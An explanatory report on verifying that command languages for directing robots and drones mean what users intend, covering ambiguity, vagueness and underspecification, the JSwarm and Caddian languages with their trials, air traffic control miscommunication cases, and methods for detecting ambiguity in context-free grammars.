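# Assurance of Human-AI Teaming Languages: Verifying That a Command Means What Its User Intends

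## What a command language for people and machines is, and what can go wrong with it

A command language is a designed set of words, signs or gestures, with rules for combining them, that people use to direct a machine. A diver's hand signals to an underwater robot can form one, as can the set phrases a search coordinator speaks to a drone. A human-AI teaming language is a command language that works in both directions, so the machine can also report its state, actions and goals. *JSwarm* (2022), a paper on steering groups of robots, uses this term for its own language. Assurance means gathering evidence that such a language works, above all that a command leads the machine to do what the user intended.

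Reports from the machine matter most when one person directs many machines. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) reviews research on swarms, groups of robots that organise themselves through local interactions. It notes that a swarm's decision cycle is normally orders of magnitude faster than a person's. Someone who can only send orders will therefore tend to discover a misunderstanding from its consequences, after the swarm has made many more decisions. A machine that reports what it is about to do gives that person a chance to object.

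### An order and its parts

Suppose two drones are searching for a missing person in a valley where a river runs from west to east. Drone 2 has been searching the north bank and is due to fly south. Drone 1 is on the south bank, about to fly north along the same line. The coordinator, who directs both by voice, says, "Drone 2, hold north of the river until Drone 1 passes."

Intent is the result the user wants, including limits the user did not state. The coordinator wants the two drones to avoid a collision and Drone 2 to resume work soon afterwards. The coordinator also expects Drone 2 to keep enough battery to fly home, without having to say so.

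The grammar is the set of rules that determine which sequences of symbols are valid commands and how those commands are structured. A small grammar for these drones might require an addressee, an action and a place, followed by an optional condition that starts with "until". The coordinator's command fits that pattern. Software that follows the grammar should reject "Drone 2, until the river hold", which doesn't fit, rather than guess what it means.

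The formal meaning is the exact machine behaviour that the language's definition assigns to a command. Suppose the designers let N stand for the area north of the river, t₀ for the moment Drone 2 receives the order, and t₁ for the first moment after t₀ at which Drone 1 reaches the north bank. They could then define the order like this:

Drone 2's position lies in N at every moment t for which t₀ ≤ t < t₁.

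This is precise, but it may surprise the coordinator. It allows Drone 2 to move anywhere on the north side rather than requiring it to hover in place. It also doesn't specify what Drone 2 does after t₁. If Drone 1 develops a fault and turns back, t₁ never comes, and Drone 2 waits until its battery runs out unless another rule prevents this.

### Between English and code

Designed command languages fall between everyday speech and program code. The coordinator could have said, "Two, hang back a minute, One's coming through," or a programmer could have written a loop that checks Drone 1's coordinates ten times a second and keeps Drone 2 inside a boundary until a condition is met. Many designed command languages are controlled natural languages, which are restricted parts of a natural language that both people and computers can read.

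*A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) describes 100 such languages based on English, the earliest from 1930. Its scope is a little wider than command languages for people and machines, since some of the 100 serve only to help people understand one another. To qualify, a language must meet four conditions. It must be based on exactly one natural language. It must be more restrictive than that language in vocabulary, grammar or meaning. Speakers of the base language must be able to understand most of it intuitively and correctly. Finally, someone must have defined it deliberately, which excludes trade jargon that develops on its own. Divers' hand signals would usually fail the first condition, so "command language" remains the broader term.

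Kuhn compares languages by scoring them from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. The two ends of each scale are ordinary English and propositional logic, a formal language that joins whole statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not".

| Dimension | What it measures | English | Propositional logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | How far a reader can get the meaning from the text alone | 1 | 5 |
| Expressiveness | How much the language can say | 5 | 1 |
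| Naturalness | How far it looks and reads like ordinary language | 5 | 1 |
| Simplicity | How little complexity the language has | 1 | 5 |

Free English lets the coordinator say anything, including things no designer foresaw, but the listener needs a great deal of context to understand a typical sentence, and a machine may lack it. According to *JSwarm*, if a robot plans in propositional logic and people address it in unrestricted natural language, its planner will misinterpret many of the sentences. A programming language removes most of the dependence on context, but the user has to learn it, and few people can write correct code in the middle of a search.

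A controlled language keeps familiar words and gives each a fixed meaning, but it mainly loses range. The coordinator cannot ask Drone 2 to "have another look at whatever that was" unless somebody built in a way to say so. This loss may matter little for a narrow job. Kuhn finds no strong dependency between any two of the four dimensions, so a gain on one does not always mean a loss on another, and a language can in principle be both natural and precise.

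Naturalness also carries its own risk. A user who already knows what "hold" means in English has little reason to look up how the designers defined it. Kuhn's condition that speakers understand the language "intuitively and correctly" is a claim about people, so inspecting the grammar cannot establish it.

### Five points where meaning can be lost

A command passes through several hands on its way from the coordinator's purpose to Drone 2's flight path. It can go wrong at each of these points:

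1. Wording: the user picks words that do not express the intent. The coordinator wants distance between two aircraft but names a place. Drone 2 can obey to the letter while hovering directly in Drone 1's path.
2. Reception: a person or a speech recogniser mishears the words. Rotor noise covers the end of the sentence, and what arrives is "Drone 2, hold north of the river", a valid order with no end.
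3. Parsing: the software receives the right words and gives them the wrong structure. If the language also has an order made of "hold" plus a compass heading, a careless parser could take "hold north" as an instruction to keep flying north.
4. Formal meaning: the software parses the order correctly, but the definition differs from what the user believes. The coordinator takes "passes" to mean that Drone 1 has flown past Drone 2. The definition above releases Drone 2 as soon as Drone 1 reaches the north bank, and so sends it south towards an aircraft that is still coming the other way.
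5. Execution: the machine does not do what the formal meaning says. Wind carries Drone 2 out over the water, or a bug treats a lost signal from Drone 1 as proof that Drone 1 has passed.

A coordinator who sees Drone 2 over the river at the wrong moment cannot tell from the flight alone which of these failures occurred. Depending on the cause, the team might need to retrain its coordinators, buy better microphones, change the grammar, rename a command or repair the flight software. To find the cause, the team needs a record of what the coordinator said, what the recogniser transcribed, how the parser structured it, and which command the drone then ran.

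Some errors are also much harder to detect than others. The software can reject an order that noise has turned into gibberish, and the coordinator can try again. But a grammar check won't catch the error if noise produces a different valid order, as with the missing "until" clause.

People can also misunderstand the machine's reports. When Drone 2 reports that it is "holding", the coordinator may think it is hovering over one spot, but the language's definition of "holding" allows it to move anywhere on the north side.

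### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

Different kinds of unclear orders need different fixes, so it helps to keep the word "ambiguous" to its narrower sense, although people often use it for any unclear order.

A command is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings, either under the language's rules or in its users' minds. For example, "until Drone 1 passes" could mean until Drone 1 passes the river or until it passes Drone 2. The language's designers can choose one meaning or provide a separate word for each.

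A word is vague when it has no exact boundary. If the coordinator had said "hold near the river", twenty metres from the bank would clearly count and two kilometres clearly would not, but nobody could say where "near" stops. A designer can replace the word with a number, but users then have one more threshold to remember, and they may remember it wrongly.

A command is underspecified when it has one meaning, but that meaning leaves open something the user cares about. The coordinator's order does not mention altitude, so every altitude satisfies it. Drone 2 might interpret the order correctly and still fly at thirty metres, where its rotors drown out the faint calls that searchers on foot are listening for.

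No practical language can eliminate underspecification, because an order that covered everything would take too long to give. Hussein and colleagues describe the same trade-off when operators delegate tasks to automation: some add more constraints, which takes longer, while others add fewer and risk the machine doing something they didn't intend. Designers have to work out which omissions are harmless and which need a safe default, such as a minimum height or a battery level at which Drone 2 turns for home regardless of its last order.

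### Verification and validation

Verification checks that the system follows the language's definition, while validation checks that the definition is what users want. A language can pass either check and fail the other.

Suppose engineers define "passes" as "reaches the north bank" and test the order a thousand times, in wind and with poor radio reception. Every time, Drone 2 waits until Drone 1 reaches the north bank and then leaves. This is an excellent verification result, but if most coordinators think "passes" means "flies past Drone 2", the drone behaved wrongly in every test. Now suppose a different team interviews coordinators first and adopts "flies past Drone 2" as the definition, but ships software that releases Drone 2 whenever Drone 1's signal drops out. The drone would be dangerous even though validation would support the definition.

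The five points divide fairly neatly along this line. Faults in parsing and execution are departures from the definition, so engineers find them through verification. Poor wording and mistaken beliefs about formal meaning arise between the person and the definition, so only validation can find them. Reception needs both verification and validation. Engineers can score a speech recogniser against recordings of known commands, but they need trials with real coordinators to learn which words they slur or swap on a noisy hillside.

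The kind of evidence also differs. The language's definition is written down, so a computer can compare the software's behaviour with it, sometimes across every possible case. The user's intent is at most partly written down, so evidence about it has to come from people, and that evidence holds only for the kinds of people and conditions tested.

### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

These questions have become practical for the US military. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), dated 13 January, announced up to $100 million in prizes for software that would translate a commander's intent "from voice, text, and haptic input into machine execution" (haptic means by touch). The unit, which is the Pentagon's outpost in Silicon Valley, partnered on the challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG),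 which works on autonomous weapons and vehicles. The group's director, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, asked for "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of menus and programming.

The release refers to translating intent, but the software receives only words or touches, so anything the commander left unsaid has to come from somewhere else. The sample orders in the guidance to companies leave a lot unsaid. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026), one of them tells vehicles to hold position, to conserve battery, and to "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". It resembles the Drone 2 order and has all three kinds of unclearness. "Unless" might cancel only the waiting, or the holding and the battery saving too. "Conserve" has no precise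 threshold. And the order does not specify what the vehicles should do if a threat does cross the line, which is likely to matter most in an armed fleet.

The guidance also covers how the machine communicates with its operators. Jamming or terrain may cut the link, so the software must work with intermittent connections and show operators a realistic picture of communications and autonomous behaviour, "preventing false assumptions of control". In the valley, a screen that still shows Drone 2 as "holding" ten minutes after its last message could lead an operator to make such an assumption.

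The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes a planned six-month competition in five phases, starting with software development, moving on to real-world testing, and later including target acquisition and engagement. Companies that failed a phase would drop out. Several defence officials wanted to limit generative AI to translating commands and not let it control the drones' behaviour. According to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI's part in the challenge fits that limit because its technology would turn spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no role in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or authorising targets.

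The limit is sensible, but it offers less protection than it may seem to, because mishearing, wrong parsing and mistaken meaning all occur during translation. A translator that drops an "until" changes what the drone does, even if it never touches the controls. There is also dispute over whether free-form speech is suitable for such orders at all. Strachan warns in *Team Players*, a trade article from February 2026, that robots need unambiguous tasking, while language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions.

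Ten months after the launch, the challenge still had no published results. On 19 November 2026 the Department of War, as the US defence department now calls itself, announced that it had advanced the programme, which it describes as letting one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles across multiple domains. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that officials hope for lighter workloads and faster responses, but gives no figure for how often the software carried out an order as the operator intended. The department says it will publish the results when the challenge is complete.

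## Two designed languages and how they tie commands to actions

Researchers have published two command languages in enough detail to show how an order is supposed to become an action. JSwarm is a written language for guiding robot swarms, and Caddian is a set of hand gestures for divers who work with underwater robots. JSwarm comes with an argument that its commands should keep their meaning inside the machine, while Caddian is supported mainly by trials in the water.

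### Guiding a swarm through a sheepdog

Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet modelled JSwarm on the way a farmer musters sheep. The farmer gives orders to a dog rather than to each sheep, and the sheep move away from the dog. In JSwarm, the sheep stand for the swarm and the dog for a vehicle that can influence it. An AI makes the dog's decisions. A human team chooses the goal, monitors the AI and corrects it when it departs from what the team wants.

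Each simulated sheep moves towards the centre of its neighbours, away from any sheep that is very close, and away from any dog it can sense. The dog switches between two behaviours. If a sheep has strayed too far from the centre of the flock, the dog goes to a point behind it and pushes it back in. Once the flock is together, the dog moves to the side of the flock farthest from the goal and drives the sheep towards it. The model represents each of these tendencies as a force vector, which has a direction and a strength, and adds the weighted vectors to get the animal's next movement.

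People can guide a simulated swarm with a few sheepdog-style commands. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) had 24 participants direct a robot helper to herd 25 simulated animals into a pen in virtual reality, in 90-second trials. Participants penned about 20 animals on average using four buttons (flank left, flank right, drive and stop), and about 10 when steering the helper with a joystick. They also rated their workload lower with the buttons (9.66 against 11.87 on a 21-point scale). The study did not use JSwarm, and the buttons came with automatic path planning, which may explain the better scores.

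The stop button also shows a difficulty with indirect control. It freezes the helper until the next command, but animals close to the helper may keep moving away from it. A user who expects "stop" to halt the flock would be wrong, even though the helper obeyed.

### Three verbs and three kinds of sentence

JSwarm takes its verbs from Jingulu, the language of the Jingili people of Australia's Northern Territory. Jingulu has only three primary verbs, which correspond to "do", "go" and "come". A speaker attaches one of them to a root with a more specific meaning, so looking at someone is "see-do", eating grass is "eat-go", and bringing something is "have-come". JSwarm's designers read "do" as staying in place, "go" as leaving and "come" as arriving.

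That gave them a verb for each kind of force. Attraction becomes COME, repulsion becomes GO, and no movement becomes DO. The dog's pull towards a stray sheep is "COME to Collection Point", and a sheep's avoidance of the dog is "GO away from sheepdog". The fit isn't perfect, since GO also covers a sheep's random wandering and its momentum, which aren't repulsions. The designers argue that the scheme extends well beyond herding. For instance, when a robot delivers a parcel, the destination attracts the parcel.

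JSwarm has three kinds of sentence, each with its own form:

| Kind | Form | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | `Subject.Verb(Space.TimeDelay.TimeDuration).SupportingVerb(Space.TimeDelay.TimeDuration).Object` | `Dog1.Come((x = 40,y = 40).0.30).Collecting(NULL.0.20).Sheep5` | Starting now, Dog 1 should reach the point (40,40) within 30 seconds and spend 20 seconds collecting Sheep 5 |
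| Intent | `Subject.DO.SupportingVerb.Object` | `Dog1.Do.Herd.Herd1` | Dog 1 should herd group 1 |
| State | `Subject.DO.SupportingVerb(Space.TimeDuration).Object` | `Dog1.Do.Driving(60).All` | Dog 1 is driving all the sheep for one minute |

People use intent sentences to give the AI goals, and the AI uses state sentences to report back. Behaviour sentences describe particular actions. The supporting verb contains the job-specific vocabulary, so a designer could replace "herd" and "drive" with words for mining or ocean cleaning without changing the grammar. Some published examples depart from these forms; for instance, the state sentence in the table leaves out the space.

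### Three levels and four requirements

A robot that follows JSwarm needs to represent its task at three levels. The control representation consists of the equations that produce movement. The reasoning representation uses statements in logic to connect the robot's goals to a plan. The communication representation consists of the sentences the robot exchanges with people and other machines.

The designers set four requirements for these representations. One of them, contextual relevance, means that each level can express everything the mission needs, including what the robot senses, what it intends and how it measures its own performance.

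Computational efficiency means that each level runs fast enough to keep up with the others. In the paper's example, the controller runs every second, the reasoner produces a plan every 5 seconds, and the robot explains itself every 20 seconds. If a sentence took 25 seconds to produce, the robot could not explain all of its actions, and its human teammates would have gaps in their understanding.

Semantic equivalence means that all levels can express the same meanings. A translation between levels must be correct (it adds no meaning) and complete (it loses none). Direct syntactic mapping means that each part of a sentence at one level matches a part at another, which makes translation faster and equivalence easier to achieve.

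### Does assurance carry over from one level to another?

Semantic equivalence is the basis of JSwarm's assurance argument, which runs as follows:

1. Engineers have assured the system at the communication level. In the paper's example, they have shown that it will neither make nor accept an unethical request.
2. The mappings between the levels are correct and complete.
3. Whatever the control level executes is therefore equivalent to a request at the communication level.
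4. The control level will therefore not produce unethical behaviour.

If translation preserves a command's meaning, engineers can check the system at whichever level is easiest and rely on the result at the others. But this works only for properties that depend solely on what the command means. An order to fly to a point on the river is harmless if the air is clear but dangerous if a rescue helicopter is hovering there, even though the translation is faithful in both cases. To rule out the dangerous flight, engineers also have to consider the conditions in which the machine acts.

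The second premise is doubtful even for the sheepdog. The designers describe their mapping between sentences and forces as one-to-one, sound and complete, but the sentences don't include the weights used to combine the forces. Suppose the collection point lies due east of the dog and a sheep stands in the way. The collection point pulls the dog with weight *a*, the sheep pushes it away with weight *r*, and both forces have strength 1. The dog's eastward movement is then *a* − *r*. If *a* is 2 and *r* is 1, the dog moves towards the sheep and may scatter the flock. If the weights are swapped, it moves west.

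Both dogs would report the same two sentences, "COME to Collection Point" and "GO away from nearby sheep". The full sentence form allows a target and times, but a reader still couldn't tell which way the dog was about to move. Designers could add the weights, but that would make the sentences harder for people to read.

The premise also describes a connection between JSwarm and the representations used for control and reasoning. The designers had not yet built this connection and list it as future work.

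Even a perfect mapping from commands to actions would ensure only that the machine translates each command correctly. The designers treat predictability, a teammate's ability to anticipate what the robot will do, as a separate matter that depends on the teammate's mental model, and they consider it less of a concern in a problem as simple as herding. Yet `Dog1.Come` can send the dog to the far end of the paddock, while an English speaker normally says "come" to bring someone closer. A user who expected the dog to return would have misunderstood the command, even though the machine translated it correctly at every level.

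Nobody has published a test of how often users make such mistakes. The introduction to *JSwarm* says that Section 6 discusses assurance, but the published Section 6 is a demonstration. In it, a dog with complete and accurate knowledge of the paddock collects a stray sheep and drives the flock to a goal, reporting every five seconds or whenever it changes behaviour. The dog sends all the messages. No person gives an order or has to interpret a report, and the paper leaves human studies to future work.

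No such study appears to have followed by December 2026. *SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) notes that JSwarm, which Abbass helped design, still needs real-world usability testing. The paper's own system instead uses language models to help turn a user's keywords into commands. In one row of the results, the command was "run right", and the module that identifies the user's intent recorded "Patrol mode activated".

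### From marker cards to hand gestures

Divers have fewer ways to give a robot orders than people on land do, because radio becomes unreliable about half a metre below the surface and acoustic modems are expensive and slow. A robot with a camera can instead read the diver's hand signals or signs that the diver holds up.

*A visual language for robot control and programming* (Dudek, Sattar and Xu, 2007) describes RoboChat, the forerunner of Caddian. The diver showed the robot a series of fiducial markers, printed patterns that a camera can identify easily. RoboChat had a formal grammar and was close to a programming language, with if-else statements, loops and macros. Dudek and colleagues compared it with ordinary gestures interpreted by a remote human operator. According to Chiarella (2023), in *Towards Multi-AUV Collaboration and Coordination*, one of RoboChat's creators later acknowledged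 that divers had to carry a separate card for every symbol and that the link between a pattern and its instruction wasn't intuitive.

Caddian uses the diver's hands instead. Chiarella, Bibuli and colleagues developed it for CADDY, a European project to build robot companions for divers, and described it in *A Novel Gesture-Based Language for Underwater Human–Robot Interaction* (2018). They started from signals divers already use and added new ones that are easy to remember. To request a photograph, for example, the diver holds out three fingers like the legs of a tripod. The 2018 version has 40 commands covering movement, tasks, settings, interruptions, feedback and problems such as cramp or lack of air.

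### How Caddian turns gestures into commands

Caddian has a context-free grammar. Each rule in such a grammar replaces a single category, such as "direction" or "number", with a string of symbols, whatever stands on either side of it. A diver starts each command with the gesture A and ends the whole message with ∀. The gesture Ψ marks the end of a number. Using the smaller grammar from the field trials, "go up 1 metre" develops like this, where S is a message and α is the content of a command:

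S → A α S → A direction number S → A up number S → A up 1 number S → A up 1 Ψ S → A up 1 Ψ ∀

The first rule turns S into a command followed by another S, so the diver can chain any number of commands. One mission in the trials was A B A carry A H ∀, in which the robot goes to the boat, picks up a tool, and comes back.

Gestures map one-to-one to written symbols, and a separate semantic function maps sequences of symbols to commands. Designers can therefore replace an awkward gesture without changing the grammar.

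The meaning of a command can depend on context even when the language has a context-free grammar. "Here" refers to the robot's position when the diver gives the command, so the robot has to store that position. The "limit" setting forbids the robot to go below its current depth, and the robot interrupts its mission if a later command would break that rule. In Chiarella's revised translation table, A no ∀ can mean either "stop what you are doing" or "no" in answer to a repeated list of gestures. The gestures are the same in both cases, so a function that translates them also needs as input whether the robot is waiting for an answer.

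### Errors and status signals

Caddian's protocol distinguishes three kinds of error. If the robot doesn't recognise a gesture, it displays an error message and the diver repeats only that gesture. If it recognises every gesture but the sequence isn't a valid command, the diver repeats the whole sequence. The third is a valid command that the diver didn't intend. To catch this error, the robot displays the sequence as text and waits for a thumbs-up before it acts. After a thumbs-down, the diver starts again, because the robot can't tell which part was wrong.

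The number marker Ψ shows why the last check matters. If a diver leaves this gesture out of "go up 1 metre", the result is A up 1 ∀, which the grammar rejects. The correct sequence for requesting a 2 by 4 metre mosaic (a composite picture of the seabed) is A Te 2 Ψ 4 Ψ ∀. Without the first Ψ, it becomes A Te 2 4 Ψ ∀, which is also valid. The robot would read the number as 24 and, since a single number stands for a square, plan to cover 24 by 24 metres. The planned area would be 576 square metres instead of 8, and only the diver can notice the error.

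The robot shows a green light when it is idle, orange when it is busy and red when it has a fault or someone has declared an emergency. If a diver approaches while the robot is busy, it suspends its work. From a safe distance of about two metres, the diver can ask about progress, abort the mission or report a problem. The robot resumes its work if the diver leaves.

*Robust Gesture-Based Communication for Underwater Human-Robot Interaction* (Gomez Chavez, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes the software that implements this. A recogniser labels each gesture, a parser groups the labels into phrases, and a syntax checker rejects incomplete ones, such as "go down" without a distance. A dispatcher holds the valid commands until the diver approves them, and a controller then turns them into movements. The team used the system to inspect the foundations of a bridge in Bremen.

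### The trials

Chiarella and colleagues report two sets of trials from 2015, one off Biograd na Moru in Croatia and the other in an outdoor pool in Genoa. Five professional divers took part after about half an hour of training. They used 22 gestures, 15 of which were already common among divers. Some of the sea trials took place in strong currents, with visibility down to 2.5 metres.

The team tested each complex sequence 15 times and reports success rates from 87% (13 successes) to 99.9% (presumably all 15), except for the mosaic command, which succeeded 60% of the time (9 successes). Even 15 successes out of 15 would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 18%. The trials show that a robot can read the gestures in rough water, but they are too few to establish that it does so reliably. The team describes them as preliminary tests of the computer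 vision.

In another test on dry land, 22 volunteers, four of them with diving experience, heard a five-minute explanation and then tried to sign six missions. They made 32 signing errors. The most frequent, made seven times, was forgetting to close a number as described above. Nine others involved confusion between "one" and "end of communication". Errors became less frequent as the test went on, which the team attributes to fast learning. But everyone did the missions in the same order, and the first three were nearly identical, so practice on one phrase may account for much of the improvement.

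### What a corpus of generated sentences can show

For the 2023 revision, Chiarella wrote a program that generates random valid Caddian sentences and used it to build a corpus. The paper gives the size of the corpus as fifty million sentences in some places and a hundred million in others. It also reports nearly 500 million commands at an average of 4.99 per sentence, which implies about a hundred million sentences.

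Engineers can use such a corpus to check whether a parser recovers the right structure for every sentence, search for sequences that lead to more than one command, and estimate how recognition errors add up. The average sentence contains about 16 symbols. If a recogniser identified 99% of gestures correctly and its errors were independent, it would get an entire sentence of that length right about 85% of the time, and the five symbols of "go up 1 metre" right about 95% of the time.

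The corpus cannot show what divers would say. The generator doesn't check whether a series of commands makes sense in context, as Chiarella acknowledges. Sentence lengths are also artificial. Although the paper mentions a normal distribution, their average and variance match an even spread from one to nine commands, so a nine-command mission is about as common as a single command. Every sentence is valid, so the corpus contains no examples of the slips that the volunteers made.

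These limits affect Chiarella's proposal to train the recogniser more intensively on the fifteen gestures that make up about 70% of the corpus. None of the fifteen is an emergency signal such as "out of air", which the revision shortened to a single gesture. A diver may need that signal only once in a career, but failing to recognise it would matter far more than missing a request for a photograph.

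### Comparing the evidence

The two languages have evidence at different points on the way from the user's purpose to the machine's action:

| Point | JSwarm | Caddian |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | No test with users | 22 volunteers signed six missions on land |
| Reception | No test | Five divers, with 15 attempts at each complex sequence |
| Parsing | Published sentence forms | Published grammar, working syntax checker and generated corpus |
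| Formal meaning | Partial mapping from sentences to forces | Translation table from sequences to commands |
| Execution | Scenario on paper | Robot carried out commands in the water, with no separate success rate |

Caddian has much stronger evidence because its designers tested the language with people and machines and recorded failures. But JSwarm comes with an attempt to explain how the meaning of a sentence carries through to the equations of motion. Caddian's published definition largely stops at the command and leaves the rest to the controller, so a robot could recognise "go up 1 metre" every time and still rise too far.

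Neither project tested whether users know what the commands will make the machine do. Caddian's volunteers had to reproduce gestures, which someone can do from memory without understanding the consequences. Nobody asked them, for example, what would happen if they set a depth limit and later sent the robot below it. A diver might expect the robot to stop at the limit and keep working there, but it would interrupt the mission.

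## Checking words and grammar for ambiguity

Some misunderstandings are caused by a command language's words or grammar, so designers can find them before anyone tries the language out. Air traffic control shows the effects of such faults in practice, since pilots and controllers use a restricted vocabulary over noisy radio and recordings often survive when something goes wrong. Cushing (1995), in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Pilot–Air Traffic Control Communications*, drew on more than 200 incidents that involved communication.

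Cushing also cites Grayson and Billings, who counted problems in 6,527 reports from pilots and controllers. They classed 529 as ambiguous phraseology and 71 as confusion between similar-sounding names or numbers. The largest category, with 1,991 reports, was failure to send a necessary message. People choose which incidents to report, so these figures aren't accident rates, but they suggest that ambiguity is a regular cause of problems, though not the main one.

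### Where a second meaning comes from

Some signals sound or look alike. A controller in southeast Asia cleared an aircraft to descend "two four zero zero", meaning 2,400 feet. The pilot replied, "OK. Four zero zero," and descended to 400 feet, with fatal results. Cushing attributes the accident to "two" and "to" sounding the same. A grammar can give some protection. If it required every altitude to have four digits, software could reject "four zero zero" as invalid.

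Other words are easy to hear but have two senses. On 17 February 1981, a controller at Santa Ana in California told Air California Flight 336 to break off its landing because another jet was taking off. The captain told the first officer to ask whether they could "hold". In aviation, "hold" means to stop what you are doing, but the captain meant "hold our course" and continue landing. Two seconds later, the controller told the other jet to "go ahead and hold". Flight 336 hit the runway with its wheels up, and the accident injured 34 people.

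The transcript only partly supports Cushing's account of this as a confusion over "hold". The first officer asked the tower, "Can we land?", so had evidently understood the captain. The two flights had similar call signs, and the captain was too late in obeying the order to go around. Still, the drone order "hold north" can be read in the same two ways.

A second sense can also come from the speaker's first language. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM pilot radioed "We are now at takeoff" as his aircraft began to roll. The controller thought the plane was waiting at the takeoff point. It hit another Boeing 747 in fog, killing 583 people. According to Cushing, Dutch expresses the English "-ing" with a word like "at" and the infinitive, so the pilot meant "taking off". Designers who check only an English dictionary would miss this sense, so they also need to ask speakers of the other languages their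 users know.

Reference is ambiguous when a phrase could pick out more than one thing. "The river" is clear in a valley with one river, but not where two meet. In 1972, a controller in Miami noticed that an Eastern Airlines jet was losing height and asked, "How are things comin' along?" The controller meant the altitude, but the crew had been dealing with a nose gear problem and took "things" to mean that. They answered "OK", which made sense to both sides. The crew didn't know they were descending, and the crash in the Everglades killed 101 people.

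Engineers can't tell from the grammar whether a phrase such as "the river" will match more than one object, because that depends on the situation. They can have the software look up each phrase on its map when an order arrives and accept the order only if exactly one object matches. The software can still choose the wrong river if the coordinator's map shows a different one.

Attachment concerns which part of a sentence a phrase belongs to. "Photograph the hiker with the spotlight" could mean that the drone should use a spotlight or that the hiker is carrying one. In speech, a pause often shows which meaning is intended. One flight instructor meant to tell a pilot "Back … on the power", but the pilot heard "Back on … the power" and added power just before touchdown. A speech recogniser that transcribes the words without the pauses would lose the only clue to the intended meaning.

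The scope of a word such as "not", "all" or "only" is the part of the sentence it applies to. "All drones may not cross the river" could mean that every drone must stay behind, or just that some must. Designers can avoid this ambiguity by providing a separate phrase for each meaning, such as "no drone may cross" and "not every drone may cross".

### One command, two trees

A written grammar makes questions of attachment and scope exact. A parse tree records which rules produced a command and how its parts nest. A context-free grammar, the kind Caddian has, is ambiguous if at least one string has two different parse trees (*Ambiguity Functions of Context-Free Grammars and Languages*).

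Take a drone grammar with four rules, where C stands for a command:

```
1.  C → C and C
2.  C → C twice
3.  C → climb
4.  C → photograph
```

"Climb and photograph twice" has two trees:

```
Tree A                          Tree B

          C                             C
        /   \                        /  |  \
       C    twice                   C  and  C
     / | \                          |      / \
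    C and C                       climb   C  twice
    |     |                               |
 climb  photograph                   photograph
```

Suppose "climb" means "rise ten metres". In Tree A, "twice" applies to the whole sequence, so the drone climbs, takes a picture, climbs again and takes another, ending up twenty metres higher. In Tree B, "twice" applies only to taking the picture, so the drone rises ten metres and takes two pictures from the same height.

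Some extra parse trees are harmless. "Climb and climb and climb" also has two trees, because the parser can group either the first two climbs or the last two, but the drone rises thirty metres either way. Basten (2008), in *The Usability of Ambiguity Detection Methods for Context-Free Grammars*, notes that ambiguities aren't always unwanted, but that designers can control them only if they know the sources.

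The designers of the drone language could remove both ambiguities by letting "twice" apply to one action at a time and by grouping every sequence from the right:

```
C → R  |  R and C
R → A  |  A twice
A → climb  |  photograph  |  begin C end
```

The vertical bar separates alternatives. "Climb and photograph twice" now has only the structure of Tree B. A coordinator who wants the other behaviour has to say "begin climb and photograph end twice", which is clumsy but unambiguous.

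### Why no program can check every grammar

Whether a context-free grammar is ambiguous is an undecidable problem, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every grammar in a finite time. Researchers have known this since 1962, as Brabrand, Giegerich and Møller note in *Analyzing Ambiguity of Context-Free Grammars*.

Engineers can search for ambiguity by listing all commands in order of length and checking whether any has two parse trees. If the grammar is ambiguous, the search eventually finds such a command. But a grammar with a rule such as R and C generates infinitely many commands. If none of them has two trees, the search never ends, and the engineers can't tell from it whether a command they haven't checked yet is ambiguous.

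No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, and the textbook proof uses a tile puzzle. Each tile has one string of letters on its top half and another on its bottom half. The player has to lay a row of tiles, with repeats allowed, so that the top and bottom halves spell the same string. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether this is possible. Any set of tiles can be turned into a grammar with two branches. One branch generates the top string of every possible row, followed by a list of the row's tiles, and the other does the same for the bottom string. A string has two parse trees exactly when both branches generate it, which happens exactly when a row solves the puzzle. An algorithm that detected every ambiguous grammar would therefore also decide every tile puzzle, which is impossible.

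The result concerns context-free grammars as a class, but engineers can still settle the question for many individual grammars. Unlike linguists, a team that designs a command language can also change the language until a check succeeds.

### What designers do instead

One option is to use only LR(k) grammars, the best-known class of grammars that are all unambiguous. A grammar is LR(k) if a parser can read each command from left to right and always choose the right structure by looking at most k symbols ahead. Since only one structure is possible at each step, no command can have two trees. The repaired drone grammar is LR(1) because, after "photograph", the parser only has to check whether the next word is "twice".

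Engineers can test for LR(k) automatically once they have chosen k, but some unambiguous grammars fail the test. For instance, a grammar for sequences built from two signals that read the same backwards can be unambiguous, yet it fails for every k because the parser can't detect when it has reached the middle. Some parsing tools resolve a conflict by applying a default rule. The command then always gets the same structure, but the tool's makers chose that structure, and the language's designers may never have considered it.

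Conservative checkers accept a wider range of grammars. Schmitz (2007), in *Conservative Ambiguity Detection in Context-Free Grammars*, requires that they produce no false negatives, meaning that they may raise false alarms but must never pass an ambiguous grammar. Brabrand and colleagues base theirs on two simpler questions: whether two rules for the same category can produce the same string, and whether a single rule can divide the same string among its parts in two ways. In the first drone grammar, rules 1 and 2 both produce "climb and photograph twice", and rule 1 can divide "climb and climb and climb" at either "and".

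These questions are also undecidable in general, so the checker approximates each set of strings with a larger, simpler set for which a computer can always work out the overlap. If the larger sets don't overlap, the original ones can't either, and the grammar is unambiguous. If they do overlap, the shared strings may all be ones that the real grammar never produces, so an engineer has to investigate.

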